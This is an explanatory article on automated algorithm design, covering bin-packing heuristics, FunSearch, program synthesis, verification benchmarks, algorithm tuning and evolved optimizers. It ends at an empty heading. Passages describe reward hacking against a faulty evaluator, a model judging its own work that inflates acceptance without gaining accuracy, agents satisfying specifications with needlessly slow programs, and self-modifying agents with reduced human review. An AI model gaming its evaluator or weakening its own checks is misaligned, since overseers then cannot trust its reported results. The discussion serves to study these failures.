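# Automated Algorithm Design and Human Supervision

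## What it means to automate the design of an algorithm

Automated algorithm design is the use of computer systems to produce algorithms. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Algorithm Design* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines an algorithm broadly, as a set of instructions or rules for solving a problem, especially on a computer. Traditionally, a person studies a problem, thinks of a procedure, writes it as a program and tests it. This can take an expert days or weeks and introduce mistakes, and it is often hard to trace afterwards why the designer made a particular choice. *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes these problems in its own field, general-purpose search methods. An automated method does some or all of the design work. During a search, it proposes algorithms or programs, called *candidates*, and keeps the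 ones that do well.

The idea of automating algorithm design is nearly as old as computing. At a 1957 summer institute on logic at Cornell University, the logician Alonzo Church posed what he called the synthesis problem, which is to find a circuit that satisfies a requirement written in a formal logic (quoted in Thomas, 2008, *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*). The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued more broadly that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and all later machines would come from such designers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets this as a feedback process in technology at large, which could run through people, AI systems and automatic tests together and need not involve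 one program that rewrites itself.

### A rule for packing bins

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of capacity 1 before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The problem arises in practice when, for example, an operator assigns jobs to machines in a computing cluster.

Suppose the items have sizes 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, in that order. This list is one *instance* of the problem. A solution is a packing, which assigns each item to a bin. An algorithm is a rule that produces a packing for any list. Two well-known rules are *first fit*, which puts each item into the earliest bin that has room, and *best fit*, which puts it into the bin where it leaves the least space. Both open a new bin when the item fits in no existing one.

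| Arriving item | First fit | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | opens bin 1 | opens bin 1 |
| 0.6 | opens bin 2 | opens bin 2 |
| 0.4 | bin 1, leaving 0.1 | bin 2, leaving 0 |
| 0.5 | opens bin 3 | bin 1, leaving 0 |

The two rules first differ at the third item. First fit puts the 0.4 in bin 1, which was the only bin with enough room for the last item, so it ends up using three bins. Best fit uses two, which is the minimum possible because the items add up to 2.0.

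Someone who only wanted to pack these four items could stop here, but the designer of an algorithm needs a placement rule that works on lists nobody has seen yet. A result on one list is very little evidence of that. With the list 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the result is reversed. Best fit leaves a gap of 0.1 in each of its first two bins and needs a third for the last item, while first fit fills two bins exactly. Over the two lists together, each rule uses five bins.

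An average score over many lists can separate the rules. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, scored each rule by how many bins it used beyond a lower bound on what any packing would need, even one made with the whole list known in advance. On one standard benchmark set, first fit used 6.42% more bins than the bound and best fit used 5.81% more. FunSearch, their system for evolving programs with a language model, found a rule that used 5.30% more. On simulated lists of 100,000 items, drawn from a distribution that resembles many real scheduling loads, the excess was 4.00% for first fit, 3.79% for best fit and 0.03% for a rule from FunSearch. Several of FunSearch's rules use the tightest bin only when the fit is very close and otherwise choose a roomier one, which avoids leaving slivers of space that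 no later item is likely to fill.

Whether a system produces a solution or an algorithm also affects how much computation it needs. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systems in which a language model solves each instance itself with systems in which it writes a reusable algorithm. Writing the algorithm takes more computation at the start, but the algorithm can then run on any number of instances without the model.

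### Four parts of every method

However different the methods look, each combines a specification, a search space, a search procedure and an evaluator.

The *specification* states what a correct or good algorithm must do. It can be given as logic, examples, tests or a score. For bin packing, it combines hard requirements (every item goes into exactly one bin, the items in a bin have a total size of at most 1, the rule may not look ahead) with a score that rewards using few bins. Church's problem has only hard requirements. *The Church Synthesis Problem over Continuous Time* (2024) states the general question in modern form: given a specification S(I, O) that relates inputs to outputs, is there a program P for which S(I, P(I)) holds for every input I? A candidate either meets such a specification or fails it, whereas a score can also rank imperfect candidates.

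The *search space* is the set of all candidates that a method can produce. A very small one would contain only first fit and best fit. FunSearch had a much larger one, in which a candidate was any program that computes a priority for each bin from the new item and the bins' remaining capacities. The item then goes to the bin with the highest priority. Best fit belongs to this space because it gives higher priority to bins that would have less space left over. A rule that remembers the sizes of earlier items is outside the space, so FunSearch could not have found one, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite earlier work in which such memory helped. A space built from elementary operations can contain algorithms unlike any that people have written, as Zhao and colleagues note, but it is harder to search than one built from ready-made components.

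The *search procedure* is the rule for choosing which candidate to produce or revise next. It might try every candidate in turn, make random changes to the best one so far, or ask a language model for a revision.

The *evaluator* is the automatic procedure that checks or scores each candidate. Depending on the problem, it may be a proof checker, a set of tests, a simulator or another trained model. In the bin-packing example, it is a short program that runs a rule on many lists and counts bins. Its results go back to the search procedure, and the cycle repeats.

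Zhao and colleagues divide the process along similar lines and write its aim as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\underset{A \in \mathcal{S}}{\arg\max}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,[P(A \mid i)]\,\big]$$

Here A is an algorithm from the search space S, i is an instance of the problem, and P(A | i) measures how well A performs on i. The inner average runs over repeated attempts at the same instance, which matters only for algorithms that make random choices; first fit and best fit do not. The outer average runs over all instances that might occur. Nobody can compute it, because there are too many instances and their distribution is usually unknown. Designers instead average over a finite sample and hope the sample is representative.

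### Held-out tests and reward hacking

A search that tries thousands of rules on the same hundred lists will find some that do well by luck or because they suit peculiarities of those lists. At the extreme, a rule could contain a stored copy of all hundred lists with a good packing for each, and it would be useless on any other list. The standard precaution is a *held-out test* on instances that were not used in the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a rule on generated lists of one length and then tested it on four benchmark sets, three of which contained longer lists. The rule's lead over best fit grew with list length, so it had generalized beyond its training data.

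In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that only 60% reported results on tasks that had not been used to select changes.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Suppose the bin-counting evaluator never checks whether a bin is over capacity. The rule "put everything into bin 1" then uses only one bin for every list and beats every rule that respects the capacity limit. A search procedure can arrive at this rule without any intent to deceive, just by favouring high scores. Testing on new lists would not expose the problem, since the same evaluator would make the same mistake on them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore ask for a final test with tasks that nobody used for selection and a grader that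 does not share the systematic errors of the evaluator that guided the search. In one experiment they cite, a model judged its own work during training. It accepted more and more of the answers, while accuracy against a hidden answer key did not change.

### Language models and harnesses

A *language model* is a neural network that has been trained on large amounts of text and code and can write and revise programs. In algorithm design, it often revises programs as part of a search procedure. Older evolutionary methods changed programs at random, using a set of edits that someone had to devise for each problem. A language model has learned common patterns from human-written code, so more of its changes make sense.

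On its own, a model only returns text in reply to text. The *harness* is the code around it that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search. With a suitable harness, the model becomes an agent, a system that acts, observes the result and acts again until it reaches a stopping condition. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that people can inspect and edit a harness, and that the agent inside it can edit it too. Editing the harness is the most concrete way for an agent to alter itself, because it can be as simple as rewriting a file, whereas changing the model's weights requires further training.

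### Systems that change themselves

Most automated design concerns a problem outside the system doing the design. For example, a system may search for a better placement rule without changing its own model, harness or search procedure. FunSearch works this way. Such a search involves no self-improvement, even if it is an *unattended run*, in which no person intervenes between the start and the final result.

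A system can also edit its own code. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent finds this pattern in its records, drafts an instruction for its own prompt to run the tests first, tries the revised prompt on held-out coding tasks and keeps it if the results improve. The revised prompt then changes how the agent handles every later task, but the agent still diagnoses faults and drafts changes using the procedure people wrote.

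A system may also change how it makes such changes. In another version of the example, the agent learns from past work and adjusts the rule for choosing training examples by counting its failures. It then replaces that method with a search that compares several possible rules. To find out whether the replacement is worth keeping, the agent has to run trial rounds of improvement and compare the resulting systems under the same external criteria and total budget. If it adopts the new method, it uses that method for all later adjustments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built such a system by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one editable program.

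A fixed improvement procedure limits what a system can become, which is why Zhang and colleagues wanted to make theirs editable, but it also gives people something stable to examine. Once the procedure can change, earlier checks on it may no longer hold, and Pu and colleagues argue that people then need to reassess those checks. If a system can alter its evaluator, a higher score might mean only that the test became easier.

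*Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement in which each improved version carries out the next round of improvement. Researchers differ on what qualifies. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies the term to any system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised version for later work and later improvement. Pu and colleagues reserve it for systems that also revise and reuse the procedure behind their changes. An agent that rewrites its harness and uses the new harness to draft the next revision, but whose improvement procedure stays fixed, meets only the broader definition.

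Neither definition specifies the role people play. In *supervised self-improvement*, a system helps to improve itself, and people decide which changes to adopt. In *autonomous self-improvement*, the system proposes, tests and adopts changes to itself with no human decision between rounds. Chen, Wang and Qu use a finer scale with three levels: (1) a person reviews each change, (2) an automatic signal selects the changes while people audit the outcomes and control release, and (3) no person reviews anything. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey at the middle level, though they add that the leading AI companies' internal practice is known only from what those companies publish.

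Systems in the middle of the scale are hard to classify as either supervised or autonomous. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that automatically reviews its past conversations, traces its errors and trains its model. These development rounds need no human decision, but a new version must pass evaluation and deployment gates before it reaches customers. Whether such a system counts as supervised depends on whether "adopting a change" means using it in development or releasing it to customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore asks that any claim of autonomous improvement specify how much people are involved, and at which points.

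## Building programs from a formal specification

Some specifications consist only of hard requirements, as Church's did. A system can then try to produce a program together with a proof that the program meets the requirements on every possible input, which no held-out test can show. Computer scientists call this task *program synthesis*. A function that returns the larger of two integers, max(x, y), is enough to show how the main methods work. Its output r has to satisfy three conditions:

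$$r \ge x, \qquad r \ge y, \qquad r = x \ \text{ or }\ r = y$$

These conditions settle which answer is right without describing any way to compute it.

### Extracting a program from a proof

In *deductive synthesis*, the system proves a theorem and obtains the program from the proof. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978; journal version 1980) gives the theorem a general form: for every input a that satisfies a condition P(a), there is an output z that satisfies R(a, z). For an integer square root, the input is a whole number n ≥ 0, and z must satisfy z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². The proof has to be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find z, because a proof that only established that some z exists would contain no program.

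The method keeps a table that pairs each goal with an output expression, which gives a correct answer whenever the goal is true. A simplified derivation of max takes four lines.

| Step | Goal still to prove | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from the specification | r ≥ x, r ≥ y, and r = x or r = y | r |
| 2. Put x for r in line 1 | x ≥ y | x |
| 3. Put y for r in line 1 | y ≥ x | y |
| 4. Combine lines 2 and 3 | nothing | if x ≥ y then x, else y |

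Line 2 omits x ≥ x and x = x because they are always true. Line 4 uses the fact that any two integers satisfy x ≥ y or y ≥ x, so one of the two outputs is always correct.

Cordell Green had already built programs from proofs in 1969, as had Waldinger and Richard Lee. According to Manna and Waldinger, those early systems had trouble with loops because their proof technique could not easily express mathematical induction. The 1978 method includes induction, so when a proof derives one case from a smaller case, the extracted program calls itself on the smaller case.

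The resulting program is correct by construction, but a person or a machine still has to find the proof. In 1978, Manna and Waldinger had no implementation and set aside the question of which rule to apply next. In *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm*, Manna and Waldinger (1981) later derived a substantial procedure that makes two logical expressions identical by substituting for their variables.

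### Learning from counterexamples

Another approach is to guess a program, look for an input on which it fails, and guess again. Armando Solar-Lezama developed this method, *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, in the 2000s. It splits the hard question behind Church's problem, whether some program satisfies the specification on every input, into two easier ones. A generator looks for a program that is right on a small set T of inputs. A checker then looks for any input on which that program is wrong and adds it to T.

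For max, T starts out empty, so the generator can propose any program, such as "return x". The checker finds the input (0, 1), where this candidate returns 0, which is less than y. The generator then proposes "return y", which is right on (0, 1). The checker finds (1, 0), where the new candidate also returns 0. No program that always returns the same variable is right on both inputs, so the generator proposes "if x ≤ y then return y, else return x". This time the checker finds no counterexample, and the loop stops.

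The last step is much stronger than passing two tests. The checker is usually an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about objects such as integers has a solution. It searches for values of x and y that would break the specification and proves that there are none. Without this step, the loop could easily have accepted a wrong program, since "return 1" and "return x + y" are also right on (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the search space contains them, the generator may propose them before the conditional, and the checker has to reject them with further counterexamples, such as (0, 0) for "return 1" and (1, 1) for "return x + y".

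Each counterexample rules out at least the candidate it refuted, so in a finite search space the loop eventually ends, either by finding a correct program or by showing that the space contains none. In an infinite space, it may run forever.

### Grammars, examples and faster machine code

Several other methods change what the user supplies, and with it what the result can promise.

| Method | Input | Output | Guarantee |
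|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-guided synthesis | A logical specification and a grammar of allowed expressions | An expression from the grammar | It meets the specification on every input |
| FlashFill | A few examples of inputs with their outputs | A program that edits text | It reproduces the examples |
| Massalin's superoptimizer | A short machine-code routine | A shorter routine | It agrees with the original on test inputs, and a person checks the rest |
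| STOKE | Machine code without loops | A faster version | It equals the original on every input, if a solver confirms this |

Researchers at three American universities set out *syntax-guided synthesis* as a common framework in 2013. The user supplies a grammar, which defines the search space. A grammar for max might allow x, y, 0, 1, addition, comparison and if-then-else. If the user leaves out if-then-else, no expression in the grammar computes max, so the search cannot succeed. Many solvers for these problems use the counterexample loop.

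FlashFill, which Sumit Gulwani developed at Microsoft and which shipped with Excel 2013, builds programs from examples instead of a logical specification. A user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", and the spreadsheet fills in the rest of the column. Many programs fit a single example. One takes the first letter of the first word, while another always writes "A", so FlashFill ranks them by how likely they are to generalize. There is no proof that it has picked the intended program, so the user has to check the filled column.

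*Superoptimization* searches for a faster or shorter program that does the same thing as a working program, which serves as the specification. Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer tried all instruction sequences in order of length. For the function that returns −1, 0 or 1 according to the sign of a number, it found a four-instruction program with no jumps, where a programmer would normally compare and branch.

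Such a search soon becomes impractical as programs get longer. If each instruction can take 50 forms, there are 125,000 programs of three instructions and almost 10¹⁷ of ten. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need about 3,000 years to test all the ten-instruction programs. STOKE (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) instead makes random changes to the code, scores each version on its errors and estimated speed, and passes promising versions to a solver that tries to prove them equivalent to the original. Like Massalin's program, it handles only short stretches of code. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) takes a related approach, using AI agents to search for a faster program and a proof that it is equivalent to the original. The agents found verified improvements in whole applications, including rewrites that removed intermediate data structures.

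### Language models that write programs with proofs

A language model can propose a plausible program without enumerating the alternatives, and it can also write a proof, which must be in a form that a machine can check. In Dafny, and in Verus, a tool for Rust programs, the programmer adds annotations such as loop invariants (statements that hold on every pass through a loop), and an SMT solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the programmer or the model writes the proof itself, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

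*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines vericoding as generating verified code from a formal specification. The procedure is similar to the counterexample loop in that the model writes the missing program and proof, the checker returns error messages, and the model revises. Models had five attempts on most tasks. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. Its most often quoted success rates, 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. The tasks differed between languages, so comparing these rates does not isolate the effect of the language. *AlgoVeri* removes that difference by posing 77 classical algorithms with identical requirements in all three languages.

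The structure of a program affects how hard it is to prove correct. *P3* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of finding the largest number in a list. A program that compares the first number with the maximum of the rest has a simple proof by induction, which follows the specification directly. A program that goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far may look more natural, but its proof needs an extra lemma about every possible starting value. If a model writes the program before planning the proof, the need for this lemma becomes apparent only when the proof gets stuck. Li and colleagues had models plan the program and proof together, which raised the share of solved tasks by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two simpler methods.

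Other benchmarks set larger or smaller tasks than writing a single function from a given specification. In Thakur, Lee and colleagues' *CLEVER* (2025), the system starts with only an English description. It writes a specification, proves it equivalent to a reference specification that it did not see while writing, and then writes a program that provably meets the reference. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on entire software repositories, in which a change to one module can break proofs in another. One task in VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust, supplies both the specification and the program and requires only the proof.

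| Benchmark | Given | To produce | Best result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, 189 Lean tasks | Specification | Program and proof | 77.2%, GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues |
| AlgoVeri in Lean, 77 tasks | Specification | Program and proof | 48.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Lean4Commit0, 108 software libraries | Specifications | Programs and proofs | 22.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 | Li and colleagues |
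| Vero, 43 repositories | Specifications | Programs and proofs | 27 of 43, GPT-5.5 | Ye and colleagues |
| CLEVER, 161 tasks | English description | Specification, program and proofs | 59 of 161, Claude Opus 4.6 | Sosso and colleagues |
| VeriContest, 1,007 tasks | Specification and program | Proof | All 1,007, Claude Opus 5.5 | Serbanuta and colleagues |

The CLEVER figure comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026). In the original evaluation, older models with ten minutes per problem had solved one problem of 161. Progress on VeriContest was just as quick. In that benchmark's original evaluation, GPT-5.5, with one attempt at each task, wrote a working program from the description 92% of the time, an adequate specification 48% of the time, and an acceptable proof only 14% of the time. A few months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving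 VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that agents using their company's tool had proved everything, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The two results are not directly comparable, because these agents could submit up to 40 times and see Lean's errors in between, but finding the proof is no longer the obstacle for programs of contest length.

On larger software, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications in Vero but completed only 27 repositories. Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications often depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never discovered. Only models older than Opus 5.5 have so far been tested on Vero and the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

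### Where the guarantee ends

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification expresses what somebody wanted. In the max example, without the condition that r equals x or y, the program "return |x| + |y|" is provably correct even though it does not always return the larger number. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case for lists, in which a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes because the specification requires only that the result be at least 0.

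The researchers also rebuilt an earlier method, in which a model writes Dafny code that is later translated to Python, and ran it on short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% had no condition on the result, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. Dafny still checked other properties, such as whether the programs terminate, and the example in the prompt had no condition on the result for the model to imitate. But the 99.1% figure alone gives a very misleading picture of what the proofs covered. In the researchers' own system, every accepted program had to refer to a specification, and 11% to 15% still failed hidden tests.

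Experts also make mistakes when writing specifications. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications to be arguably erroneous, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification had "P and Q" where it needed "if P, then Q". The first version requires P to be true even when P is a condition on the input, which the program cannot control. Attempting a proof exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. In most of the other cases, the agents proved a program correct against the wrong requirement. For another 13 problems, the English description could reasonably be read differently from the reference specification. When the agents worked from their own specifications, the best system succeeded on 96.2% of the 157 feasible problems, although the agents themselves judged whether those specifications were valid.

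Omitting requirements that seem too obvious to write down also causes trouble. The specifications in Verina and AlgoVeri do not mention running time. Li and colleagues saw agents satisfy some of them with exponential-time programs, and added instructions in plain English to prevent this. In Vero, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify and still met every stated requirement.

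A verified program also runs alongside unverified code. Lean (2026) presented a project in which an AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. A program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, though the project proved further properties. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes more than 105 million automated test runs on the code. The tests found no memory errors in the verified part, but they did find a crash in the module that reads archive headers, for which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in the runtime system that every Lean program depends on.

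The proof checker itself can be wrong. In July 2026 the Lean developers (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. One of the independent checkers did not have this bug, but a proof could have exploited a different bug in that checker at the same time.

Many goals have no adequate formal statement. For the bin-packing rules described earlier, it is possible to prove that no bin exceeds its capacity, but proving that a rule will use few bins on next month's jobs requires a mathematical description of those jobs. Li and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary software libraries, whose intended behaviour is spread across source code, tests, documentation and the ways people use them. A Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving the change worthwhile, would also need a formal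 definition of "worthwhile".

### How much a person must read

If the checker is trustworthy, nobody has to read the proof, which saves a lot of reading. A typical GPT-5.5 solution to Vero had about 65 lines of program and more than 1,000 lines of proof. A reader can also skip much of the program if speed and readability do not matter.

People still have to read the specification, which can be long. Vero has 2,705 specifications for 43 repositories, or about 63 per repository, so reading them may take as long as reading the program. Readers also have to follow the definitions a specification uses, since an error in a helper definition changes the meaning of every statement that depends on it. The zlib case shows that someone must find out which modules have no theorems and read or test those in the usual way.

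Tests can do part of this work if people apply them to the specification itself. A good specification accepts outputs known to be correct and rejects outputs known to be wrong. The requirement "at least 0" fails because it accepts 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7. Serbanuta and colleagues checked 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications with such tests. AI agents compared another 169 with the originals one by one, but reviewed only a sample of 40 from a further 178. For the last two, the researchers checked every answer that the translated specification accepted. The researchers had expert-reviewed originals to compare the translations with. A person who commissions new software usually has only an intention, and has to decide which outputs count as correct before any such test can run.

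## Choosing, tuning and combining existing algorithms

When a goal has no adequate formal statement, a designer can still measure how well an algorithm performs on sample instances. The simplest methods that use these measurements choose among algorithms people have written, adjust their settings or recombine their parts. Other methods build programs from basic operations such as addition and multiplication.

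### Choosing an algorithm for each instance

In the bin-packing example, first fit and best fit each used five bins over the two lists, but someone who picked the right rule for each list would have used only four. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a report that appeared in print the next year, put the task in general form: find a mapping from problem instances to algorithms that gives the best performance. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for this task, expresses it as finding the function s that optimizes

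$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,m(i, s(i))\,\big]$$

where i is an instance from the distribution D, s(i) is the algorithm chosen for it, and m measures how well that algorithm does.

Algorithm selection is meant to avoid trying every algorithm on an instance, so Rice's refined model maps *features*, which are measurable properties of the instance, to an algorithm. In online packing, the features would have to be properties known before the first item arrives, such as the customer's name or the time of day.

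SATzilla is a well-known algorithm selector for SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware and software, and a solver that is fast on one formula may be very slow on another. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) collected 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions, ran seven solvers on them and computed 48 features of each formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and the progress of a short trial search. They then fitted a regression model for each solver to predict the logarithm of its running time from these features.

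Given a new formula, SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy. It then computes the features, predicts each solver's running time and runs the solver with the lowest prediction. If the features take more than 60 seconds to compute, it uses a fixed backup solver instead.

On held-out formulas of all kinds, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, while the best single solver took 389. On industrial formulas alone, SATzilla was only about 23% faster than the best single solver. The features of industrial formulas were slow to compute, and the computation hit the time limit on 15.5% of these formulas.

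### Tuning an algorithm's parameters

*Algorithm configuration* keeps one algorithm and searches for good values of its parameters. Take a packing rule with a single parameter t: put the item in the tightest bin if that leaves a gap of at most t, and otherwise in the roomiest bin. With t = 1 this is best fit, and smaller values bring it closer to the rules that FunSearch found. Schede, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration*, define the ideal setting as

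$$\theta^* \in \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \int_{\mathcal{I}} c(i, \theta)\, d\mathcal{P}(i)$$

Here θ is a setting of all the parameters, Θ is the set of allowed settings, and c(i, θ) is the cost of running the algorithm with setting θ on instance i, such as the running time in seconds or the number of bins used. The integral is the expected cost over the distribution P of instances. In practice, a tuner minimizes the average cost on a set of training instances. Algorithm selection is the special case with one parameter, the choice of algorithm, whose value can differ between instances.

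*Racing* saves time by giving poor settings few runs. To tune t, a race would run every value on one list, drop those that a statistical test shows are clearly worse than others, and repeat with the remaining values on the next list. The original method, F-Race, has to start with every setting, which is impractical for large spaces. irace starts with a random sample of settings instead. *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017) describes how irace then shifts its sampling towards the settings that did well and holds another race.

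*Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*, by Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, introduced SMAC, which uses the results so far to predict how an algorithm will perform with untried settings. Its model can be a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. SMAC picks settings that look promising, tests each against the current best one and refits the model with the new results. According to Hutter's slides on the method, it often rejects a poor setting after a single run.

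One of the largest reported speed-ups came from ParamILS, an older tuner that changes one parameter at a time, keeps improvements, and makes several random changes at once when it gets stuck. In *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures*, Hutter, Babić and colleagues applied it to SPEAR, a SAT solver with 26 parameters and about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible settings. They split 604 software verification formulas equally into training and test sets, ran ten copies of the tuner for three days, and kept the setting that did best in training. On the test set, SPEAR's original setting failed to solve four formulas within 10,000 seconds and averaged 787 seconds on the rest. The tuned setting solved those four and averaged 1.35 seconds on the rest, over 500 times faster.

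The comparison is fair in that the test formulas played no part in tuning, but the original setting was a weak baseline. SPEAR's developer had spent a week optimizing it by hand on only a few small and medium-sized formulas. The tuned SPEAR was also about 100 times faster than MiniSAT, a leading solver of the time, which averaged 161 seconds on the full test set. On a set of hardware formulas, tuning made SPEAR 4.5 times faster.

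### Evolving a program from parts

A parameter can also determine which components an algorithm contains. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) reviews SATenstein, a framework that combines components from three families of SAT solver. Its 41 parameters allow almost five trillion different solvers. The ParamILS tuning tool found versions that beat eleven leading solvers of the same type on each of six sets of formulas.

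A *hyper-heuristic* searches over heuristics instead of directly over solutions. Some hyper-heuristics switch between existing rules while solving an instance, for example by using first fit for large items and best fit for small ones. Others generate new rules, often by *genetic programming*, which John Koza popularized in a 1992 book. Genetic programming represents each program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs or constants at the tips.

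Suppose each tree computes a bin's priority from the item's size s and the bin's remaining capacity r, as FunSearch's programs did, and that ties go to the earliest bin.

```
 Parent A      Parent B      Child

    +             −            −
   / \           / \          / \
  r   s         1   s        1   r
```

1. *Population.* The search starts with many random trees, including A and B. Program A prefers the roomiest bin. Program B gives every bin the same priority, so it behaves like first fit.
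2. *Selection.* The evaluator scores each program. To choose a parent, the search can draw a few programs at random and take the best of them, a method called tournament selection. On the list 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, A and B both use three bins.
3. *Crossover.* The search replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of the other. Putting the r from A in place of the s in B gives 1 − r, which prefers the fullest bin. This is best fit, and it uses two bins.
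4. *Mutation.* The search makes a random change to a program. Changing the minus sign in the child to a plus gives 1 + r, which prefers the roomiest bin again.
5. *Replacement.* The new programs take the place of old or poor ones, and the cycle repeats.

The child's advantage comes from this one list, and on the other list from the earlier example it does worse than both parents.

In 2006, Edmund Burke, Matthew Hyde and Graham Kendall used genetic programming to evolve bin-packing rules inside a fixed loop over the open bins. Their best programs behaved like first fit, a good rule that the search had not been given but that people had known for decades.

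### Learning algorithms from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to evolve whole machine-learning algorithms with as little human design as possible. Each candidate had three functions, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. In the main experiments, all three started empty, and the search filled them with operations chosen from a set of 65, which the researchers limited to roughly high-school mathematics. The search used tournament selection and mutation but not crossover, which had not helped in early trials.

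Good programs are extremely rare in such a search space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship in a reduced search space, only about one random program in ten million matched a standard method. In a harder experiment, evolutionary search rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. But the researchers had allowed only operations that such networks use and had fixed the length of each function.

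They then removed those restrictions and searched for programs that could tell two classes of small images apart. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on the final test, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total computation. The evolved program contained several techniques that people already used, such as adding noise to the inputs and combining the weights from different stages of training.

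Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, chose a narrower target, the *optimizer*, which is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. They started from AdamW, the standard optimizer, and evolved programs from 45 mathematical functions. Starting from scratch would probably have failed: the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. The search led to an optimizer called Lion, which at each step computes

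$$u = \operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g\big)$$
$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w)$$
$$m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\, g$$

where w is the weights, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), and m is a running average of past gradients. The learning rate η sets the step size, λ pulls the weights towards zero, and β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.99 by default. Because of the sign function, u is +1 or −1 for nearly every weight, however large or small the gradient. AdamW scales its steps using a second running average, which Lion does not need to store.

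Lion's advantage varied with the task. It raised the accuracy of one image model from 75.48% to 77.44%, but the gain shrank to 0.65 points when training used stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the images). In some image experiments it matched AdamW with a fifth of the computation. When Chen and colleagues trained language models on a 1.6-trillion-token dataset, the models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with another optimizer, but did somewhat better on other tasks. Google also deployed Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

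Lion has not settled which optimizer to use. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW with Muon, a newer human-designed optimizer, but does not include Lion. Automated searches have continued, and *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports an evolved rule that improves on Adam, AdamW's predecessor, in image tasks. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes a trade-off between unrestricted code search, which produces many invalid programs that are hard to check, and narrow search spaces, which yield only variants of known methods. It proposes a special programming language that rules out many invalid optimizers but still allows varied mechanisms. *RecRSI* (2026) traces the development from AutoML-Zero to FunSearch and later systems in which a language model writes the new candidates.

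### No free lunch, and overfitting

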